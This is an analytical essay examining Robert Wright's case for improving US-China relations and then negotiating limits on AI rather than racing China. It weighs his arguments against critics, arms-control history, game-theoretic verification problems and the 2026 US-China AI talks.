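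Hawks can also make their case without claiming that China wants to export its system. A Belfer Center report describes AI as "mission critical" for a party that has to control 1.4 billion people. China already uses automated surveillance to repress the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It restricted Australian imports after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and punished Lithuania for letting Taiwan open an office under its own name. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards for the arrest of critics living abroad.

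In each of these cases, China was trying to control what foreigners and exiles do and say about China, not to change another country's form of government. With superintelligence, it could try much harder. Wright may well be right that China doesn't want to remake the world in its image, but Chinese dominance could still be very bad for people outside China.

### The view from Mars

In February 2026, Wright wrote in NonZero that he would accept, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarianism made a Chinese victory distinctively concerning. He then asked why an American victory wasn't concerning too. He imagined an extraterrestrial who had watched the Earth for half a century, and asked which country it would expect to do more damage if a new technology gave that country power over the whole planet.

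In June, Wright told Rozenshtein that a Martian observer would notice that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979. By Wright's count, the United States had done so illegally an average of at least once per president. His opposition to American wars bears most directly on his argument about AI here, where he uses those wars as evidence about who can be trusted with superintelligence.

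The American figure is consistent with the list he gave in February, which has seven clear violations of the UN Charter:

- Grenada, 1983 (invasion)
- Panama, 1989 (invasion)
- Serbia, 1999 (bombing)
- Iraq, 2003 (invasion)
- Iraq, 2020 (an air strike that killed Iran's top general)
- Iran, June 2025 (air attack)
- Venezuela, January 2026 (invasion)

The seven presidents since Jimmy Carter have averaged one attack each. Trump ordered three of the seven. Obama and Biden ordered none, though Wright considers Obama's operations in Libya and Syria arguably illegal.

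His claim about China is less accurate. Chinese troops withdrew from Vietnam about a month after they invaded in 1979, but fighting on the border continued through the 1980s. In 1984 China seized several hills on the border from Vietnamese forces, and in 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese while taking Johnson South Reef in the South China Sea. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and at least 24 died. More recently, Chinese coastguard ships have rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them.

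Wright calls the clashes with the Philippines heavy-handed. But he wrote in February that China hadn't launched "a military assault on a sovereign nation since 1979", and the fighting in 1984 and 1988 contradicts that. He could still say that China has not carried out a large invasion or bombing campaign since then, which is a big difference from the United States. All these clashes were also over territory that China claims. That might reassure Brazil, but it is little comfort to Taiwan, which China also claims.

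Neither record is a good guide to what a country would do with far more power. For most of this period China lacked the means to attack a distant country, while the United States had ships, aircraft and bases all over the world. China also became more aggressive at sea as its navy grew. It took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and soon afterwards began building military bases on artificial islands.

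Hawks can also cite a precedent from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. This is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at the time and had just dropped two on Japanese cities.

The Martian also ignores what hawks care about most. Wright wants to judge countries by how they treat other countries, because international law forbids aggression, not autocracy. If one government controlled the planet, though, the difference between foreign and domestic conduct would matter much less, and how it already treated its own people would be a reasonable guide to how it would treat everyone else. China has no competitive national elections and represses its critics far more severely than the United States does. Wright fairly points out that the United States imprisons a much larger share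 of its population, but Americans can campaign against that policy and vote for people who will change it.

So the comparison doesn't show that the United States would be the worse hegemon. Wright told Rozenshtein that he wasn't proposing to give China the power instead, and he favours a rough balance between the two. The Martian example better supports that balance, because all the countries on the list were too weak to retaliate against American territory. A country with a monopoly on superintelligence might find every other country that weak.

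### How hostility feeds itself

Wright also argues that treating China as an enemy makes it behave more like one. American officials describe chip controls and support for Taiwan as defensive. Wright says many Chinese people think the real purpose is to keep China down and respond in kind, which starts the cycle he sees behind the First World War.

Wright gave Labenz the example of a Boeing aircraft that China bought for its leader and that turned out to be full of listening devices. He wasn't certain the story was true, but he said that everyone in China had heard it and that Labenz's ignorance of it showed how the American media filter the news. The filtering was less complete than he suggested, since The Washington Post and the Financial Times reported the discovery in January 2002, though few Americans seem to remember it.

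Amodei's plan for an "eternal 1991" is a better example. He sees 1991 as the year democracy gained the upper hand, but Chinese leaders see it as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost its country, and Xi has lectured officials on how to avoid the same fate. They are unlikely to see the plan as defensive, however sincerely Amodei means it. The plan also works against the international cooperation he needs. Wright argued in NonZero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* that addressing the dangers AI safety advocates fear requires close cooperation between countries, and that a struggle for "supremacy" makes this unlikely.

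But American hostility can't explain everything China does. China took Scarborough Shoal and began mass detentions in Xinjiang before the trade war of 2018 and long before the chip controls. Wright accepts that Xi has concentrated power and that China is sometimes belligerent in its region. A friendlier American policy might therefore reduce the danger of war over AI but do little for the Uyghurs or the Philippines.

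### "But China!"

Wright uses "But China!" for the claim that America can't regulate AI because China would get ahead. In *But China!*, Kuo introduced the claim as the talking point Wright thinks is most likely to mislead people. The AI industry has promoted it energetically. When Trump returned to office in 2025, Alexandr Wang addressed a message to him reading "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

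The AI leaders who want to beat China have a financial interest in avoiding regulation, but that doesn't make them wrong. Wright's better reply is that fear of China is also a reason to slow down. In NonZero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, he asked what would happen if America rushed ahead and fell into chaos while China stayed intact. He considers this one of the more plausible ways for America to lose.

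The chaos Wright has in mind would begin with fairly ordinary problems. AI will force many people to look for new jobs at about the same time, and it will disrupt families and friendships. It could also help someone make a biological weapon. Wright doesn't think all of this has to end badly, but he thinks people need time to adapt. When AI companies complain that a regulation would slow them down, he would like to answer that slowing them down is the point. He was not reassured when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that superintelligence would probably be needed to work out how to govern superintelligence.

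Disorder would also make it easier for someone to seize power at home. Wright told Labenz that a destabilised country is the "backdoor" to the kind of authoritarianism the race is supposed to prevent. This is a good objection to Amodei in particular, because he himself fears AI in the hands of autocrats.

The weak part of Wright's argument is its assumption that China would stay intact. If China develops AI just as fast, its people will lose jobs too, and its government will face many of the same dangers. Wright needs a reason to expect China either to cope better, perhaps because its government controls companies and public debate more tightly, or to slow down as well. This weakness has mattered more since November 2026, when he called for a national AI pause that would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue.

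### Amodei and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Amodei became a hero to many people who share Wright's dislike of militarism. Platformer reported that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Amodei wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When he refused to give way, the Trump administration said the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology. It also said it would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

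Wright credited Amodei with courage and hoped Anthropic would win, but in NonZero he warned other advocates of restraint not to expect too much. Amodei had written that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracy, and objected only that they were not yet reliable. He had not opposed the use of Claude in the attack on Venezuela, which Wright considers plainly illegal. Some people took an Anthropic employee's question to Palantir about Claude's part in the attack as a protest, but Anthropic made clear that it had no objection. In the same piece, Wright called Amodei's strategy toward China "completely bonkers."

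Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* was harsher. It quoted Amodei's statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", and criticised him for waiting for the government to drop him when he could have walked away. One of Wright's readers took the opposite side, asking why Wright would use a brave decision to criticise the man who made it.

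Wright said he would have accepted "all lawful uses" if "lawful" included international law. That condition would have ruled out using Claude in Venezuela, on his reading of the UN Charter. But the government would presumably have disputed his reading, and a company that wanted to enforce the clause would have had to decide for itself whether each war was legal. Amodei's two exclusions were much narrower and would have been easier to apply.

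The same week, Anthropic gave up the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Wright cited the reversal to dispute Amodei's reputation for unyielding commitment to safety. It also counts against the idea that a lead over China would give Anthropic time to be careful, because its closest competitors are American and beating China would not make them slow down.

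## Wright's remedy: better relations with China, then agreements on AI

Wright's alternative to racing China is to repair relations with it first and then negotiate limits on AI. He made the case in June 2023, in an essay that also ran in The Washington Post. Sam Altman had just suggested to the Senate that companies should need a federal licence to build the most powerful AI models. Wright thought domestic rules like this were not enough. He wanted American foreign policy to change as much as it had after the diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 for "containing" the Soviet Union, but this time towards engagement. He argued that the United States should reverse its slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide AI. He thought the prospect of serious social disruption was reason enough to do this, even for readers who didn't believe that AI might wipe out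 humanity.

The comparison with Kennan shows how large a change Wright wants, but it obscures the difficulty of securing China's cooperation. Engagement requires Chinese leaders to see something to gain too, whereas the United States could contain the Soviet Union without Soviet consent.

### Two ways for both countries to lose

In April 2026, after Anthropic described its unreleased model Mythos, Wright gave his clearest account of what both countries could gain. Mythos was better than any earlier model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the United States and China should deal with the problem through dialogue. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, replied that no dialogue would stop states from wanting to hack each other, and that the problem, unlike a pandemic, did not threaten everyone.

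Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, argued that the danger from AI is very much like a pandemic. A terrorist group might get hold of AI hackers that copy themselves, spread across borders and destroy much of the world's communications, energy or financial systems. Or the American or Chinese government might mistake a computer failure for the start of a cyberattack and hit back in fear. Both countries would lose in either case, so each has a selfish reason to cooperate.

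Schneider is right that spying will continue, but that doesn't answer Wright, since countries that spy on each other can still both want to keep terrorists from getting these tools. Wright's examples support only fairly modest cooperation, though, which the two governments could manage while competing hard over everything else. They could agree on how companies should secure dangerous models against theft. They also need a quick way to ask each other what happened after an attack, so that neither retaliates by mistake.

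Wright was most annoyed that people in Washington weren't discussing even this much. Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, two former Biden officials, spent a whole ChinaTalk episode on Mythos without mentioning a possible agreement on AI cyberweapons. They briefly discussed international norms, doubted that these would help, and agreed that America should keep its lead.

### Nixon's missile treaty

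Wright's precedent for restraint is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could start a nuclear war and survive the retaliation, so each side agreed to limit its defences and remain vulnerable. Wright uses the treaty to show that a country can become safer by not building something, provided its rival verifiably does the same.

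The treaty is a good example of that, but it gives little support to his view that relations must improve first. The two governments were trying to reduce tensions, but they were still enemies. The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam, and Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours only weeks before he signed. They could make the deal without much trust because satellites could detect the large radars and launch sites that missile defence required.

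AI is harder to monitor. Wright concedes that keeping the peace is much more challenging now than in Nixon's day, citing cyberattacks, which often have no clear "return address". A government that can't tell who attacked it can't reliably threaten to retaliate, so deterrence is weaker. The same uncertainty would make a treaty against cyberattacks hard to enforce.

### The order of steps

In his November 2024 conversation with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, Wright gave what he warned was a vague answer about how he would begin. He would stop demanding that China fix its human-rights record as a condition of good relations, and would drop the sanctions that go with those demands.

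Next he would try to take Taiwan "off the table" for the rest of the president's term. China would promise not to invade or stage threatening military displays. The United States would send no more weapons, and the president would do everything possible to prevent visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as speaker of the House in 2022. Wright would also look for rules to calm the disputes over islands near the Philippines. The two governments would take up AI only after these steps, with inspectors visiting data centres and a regular exchange of credible data. Wright said that if China refused, the United States would at least have tried.

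The Taiwan exchange favors China, which could break its promise at any time, while Taiwan might need years to make up for weapons it hadn't received. China could also use the pause to build up its forces. Wright would answer that the arms shipments make China more inclined to attack. That may be true, but he is asking Taiwan to bear most of the risk if he is wrong. Congress would also object, since the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it American policy to provide the island with defensive arms.

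A promise that lasts one presidential term is also a weak basis for controlling AI. In the same conversation, Wright criticised the plan to gain a decisive lead over China because it assumes America can follow one strategy for years, when it may elect a new president every four. His own plan depends at least as much on American policy staying consistent from one president to the next.

### Silence about Xinjiang

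Wright doesn't deny that there is a moral case against dropping human-rights sanctions. He told Labenz that what was happening to the Uyghurs was horrible, but that the United States had no leverage over it. He said that even targeted sanctions put innocent Uyghurs out of work.

If he is right about the results, sanctions are a bad way to change Chinese policy, but they can have other purposes. Since 2022, American law has barred imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that forced labour played no part in making them. A person could think the law will never change Chinese policy and still not want to buy the goods. Wright's argument works better against lecturing China in public, which does China very little harm. The United States could stop the lecturing and keep the import ban, though China might not consider that much of a concession.

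### Organic transparency

Wright doubts that a few narrow agreements will be enough as AI improves. When he and Rozenshtein discussed *The God Test* in June 2026, he accepted that two countries could have a tense relationship and "still work out some deals". But he thinks a country will need to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, and that formal monitoring will miss too much.

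Wright therefore wants what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge countries gain of each other through close involvement and good relations. He didn't explain how this would work, but it might, for example, be harder to staff a secret project unnoticed if Chinese and American researchers regularly worked together, took jobs in each other's countries and gossiped at conferences. He told Labenz that nobody would think it impossible to arrange AI inspections with Britain. The technical problem would be the same as with China, but the two sides would fear each other less and let inspectors see more.

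Friendly countries do keep secrets, however. In the 1960s Israel hid the purpose of its Dimona nuclear reactor from the United States, even though they were on good terms and American inspectors visited the site. Close contact also makes it easier to steal technology, so governments might restrict contact as AI becomes more valuable. The benefits might also be uneven. Labenz thought China could already see much more of the West than the West could see of China. If so, the Chinese government would have to do most of the opening up.

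Organic transparency could still supplement inspections. It might give the first hint that something was wrong, which inspectors could then investigate. It can't replace inspections, and Wright doesn't suggest that it should.

### Global governance

Some dangers would require more than an agreement between two countries, because a bioweapon or an AI hacker could come from almost anywhere. Rozenshtein thought the book's answer amounted to a kind of world government. Wright prefers the term "global governance", partly because it annoys people slightly less and because "world government" suggests too much central power.

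He thinks concentrated power is especially dangerous when the people who hold it also control AI. A totalitarian world government, unlike a totalitarian national one, would have no foreign rivals. He therefore wants any global system to be as decentralised as possible, to give nations a continuing say, and to go no further than the technology requires. The United States and China could do a great deal by themselves, and he calls joint action by the two international governance.

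This is sensible, but it leaves open who would act if the United States or China broke the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A decentralised AI agency would probably have the same problem. It could announce that one country was cheating, but the other would have to decide how to respond.

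### Why hawks are not persuaded

Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, told Wright that even the most extreme China hawks would welcome cooperation if they could get it, just as early Cold War strategists would have liked to be friends with the Soviet Union and throw away all the bombs. He said the real question was whether institutions could make cooperation hold when each side had reason to cheat.

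Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If one secretly races while the other slows down, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both are better off slowing down together than racing, so the game is non-zero-sum, as Wright says. But whatever one country does, the other does better by racing, so without some way to catch cheating, both will race and get 1.

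Suppose there is a probability *p* that the other country discovers the cheating in time and starts racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*p* on average, which is worse than complying once *p* is above one third. Inspectors might catch cheating that often. But if winning the race means dominating the world, successful cheating might be worth 10 instead of 4. The average then becomes 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors would need to catch cheating almost four times in five to deter it.

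Under Wright's plan, inspections and organic transparency would raise the chance of catching a cheat, and better relations might make dominance seem less worth having. But no one knows how to make detection likely enough. As Labenz pointed out, both countries will go on building data centres, and outsiders can't tell what those centres are computing. Even if the two governments agreed to a joint project, each would wonder whether the other was continuing its own work in secret.

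Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a blog review by a longtime reader of Wright, adds that countries give up more by restraining AI than by restraining nuclear weapons. Two countries that both give up a weapon may be as well off as before, but if both stop improving AI, they lose something that companies and governments could profit from right away. This is a strong objection to a general halt, but a weaker one to a ban on a particular danger, such as AI hackers that copy themselves, since very few legitimate businesses need those.

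When Rozenshtein asked how the world would get to such cooperation, Wright talked about human psychology. He said the hostility towards China in Washington showed how big the challenge was. His answer explains why Americans don't try harder to reach a deal, but not how they could check that China is keeping one.

### Meditation and *The God Test*

The title of Wright's book refers mainly to the kind of test a god might set for humanity, in which people can be saved only if they become better. Wright thinks that to do so they will have to overcome what he calls the psychology of tribalism, the inborn biases that make people think their own side is right. He recommends mindfulness meditation because it has worked for him, but says there are other ways to reach a more objective view. He told Lichtenberg that he uses "enlightenment" to mean clarity of perception and thought.

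Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, had criticised Trump for not challenging Xi over China's bullying of its neighbours. Wright used this as a practical example, saying the Chinese would have laughed at such a challenge, and rightly, because the United States had just invaded Venezuela. An American negotiator can see this without meditating, but needs to ask how the complaint would sound in Beijing.

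Reviewers mostly liked Wright but doubted his solution. Publishers Weekly called *The God Test* "intriguing but unconvincing". Scialabba (2026), writing in UnHerd, thought the case for international governance was obvious, but so was the case for nuclear disarmament 60 years ago and for cutting greenhouse gases 30 years ago. The New Republic's reviewer shared Wright's liking for global institutions but not his hope that a common threat would unite people, noting that nuclear war had threatened everyone for 80 years and had "made us neither wiser nor more cooperative".

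The history of nuclear arms control is encouraging for agreements on AI, and it suggests that Wright asks for more enlightenment than they require. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, banned most nuclear tests and eventually destroyed tens of thousands of warheads, all without becoming noticeably less tribal. Finite Ape notes that Wright himself uses the crisis to show what cognitive empathy can do. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to understand each other well enough to find a way out, which is much less than a moral change in the whole species.

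Bayesian Investor's *Book review* was more sympathetic. The reviewer had meditated for about 20 years and had got better at noticing and moderating his own tribal motives. He wouldn't normally expect such a change to spread soon enough, but he saw some hope in the common threat from AI and in the incentives AI companies have had to make chatbots that reduce political hostility. He still found the advice "underwhelming" compared with the book's talk of cosmic importance, and wished Wright had said which policies to adopt.

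### What Quincy analysts propose

Analysts at the Quincy Institute also want better relations with China, but they rely less than Wright does on changing how people think. Jake Werner, who works on East Asia there, argued in 2023 that Washington was moving from competing with China to excluding it from advanced industries, and that exclusion was much more likely to end in conflict. The chip controls are an example of this exclusion. Werner mainly wants to reform the world economy so that both countries have room to grow, which would give China a material reason to cooperate.

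Wright's colleague Michael Swaine has proposed a more cautious exchange over Taiwan. Washington would make its "One China" policy credible again by showing that it doesn't seek the island's permanent separation, and Beijing would show that it still prefers to unify peacefully. Both governments already claim to hold these positions, so a new president could more easily keep the bargain. Wright's version would bring quicker relief if it worked, but it requires much bigger promises from both leaders.

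### What the talks have achieved

The two governments have made some progress on AI without following the sequence Wright proposes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Labenz called this the "absolute minimum" to hope for from sensible leaders, though he was glad to have it. In June 2026, after Trump met Xi in Beijing, Wright told Lichtenberg that renewed dialogue on AI safety made him cautiously hopeful.

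Xi made a state visit to Washington that September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two sides agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November and sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue".

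The incident channel is close to what would be needed in Wright's example of a misread computer failure. But a hotline works only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. This supports Wright's view that the relationship matters as well as the equipment.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a small version of the data exchange Wright wants. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military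 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean very little. Humans were presumably involved when Palantir's software processed the list of opening-day targets for the American war with Iran, and Wright says that list seems to have included an elementary school.

Trump has come closer to Wright's first step than Biden did. He has been warm towards Xi and, as Burns complained, has not lectured him about China's behaviour in its region. So far this has brought more talks, but no limits on what either country may build and no inspectors in data centres. Trump has shown little interest in such limits. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

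Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was only a partial test of Wright's plan, because the United States kept up the technological pressure that he wants to end. The new American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but also an unresolved dispute over AI chips. Analysts quoted the next day in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test how long the goodwill would last.
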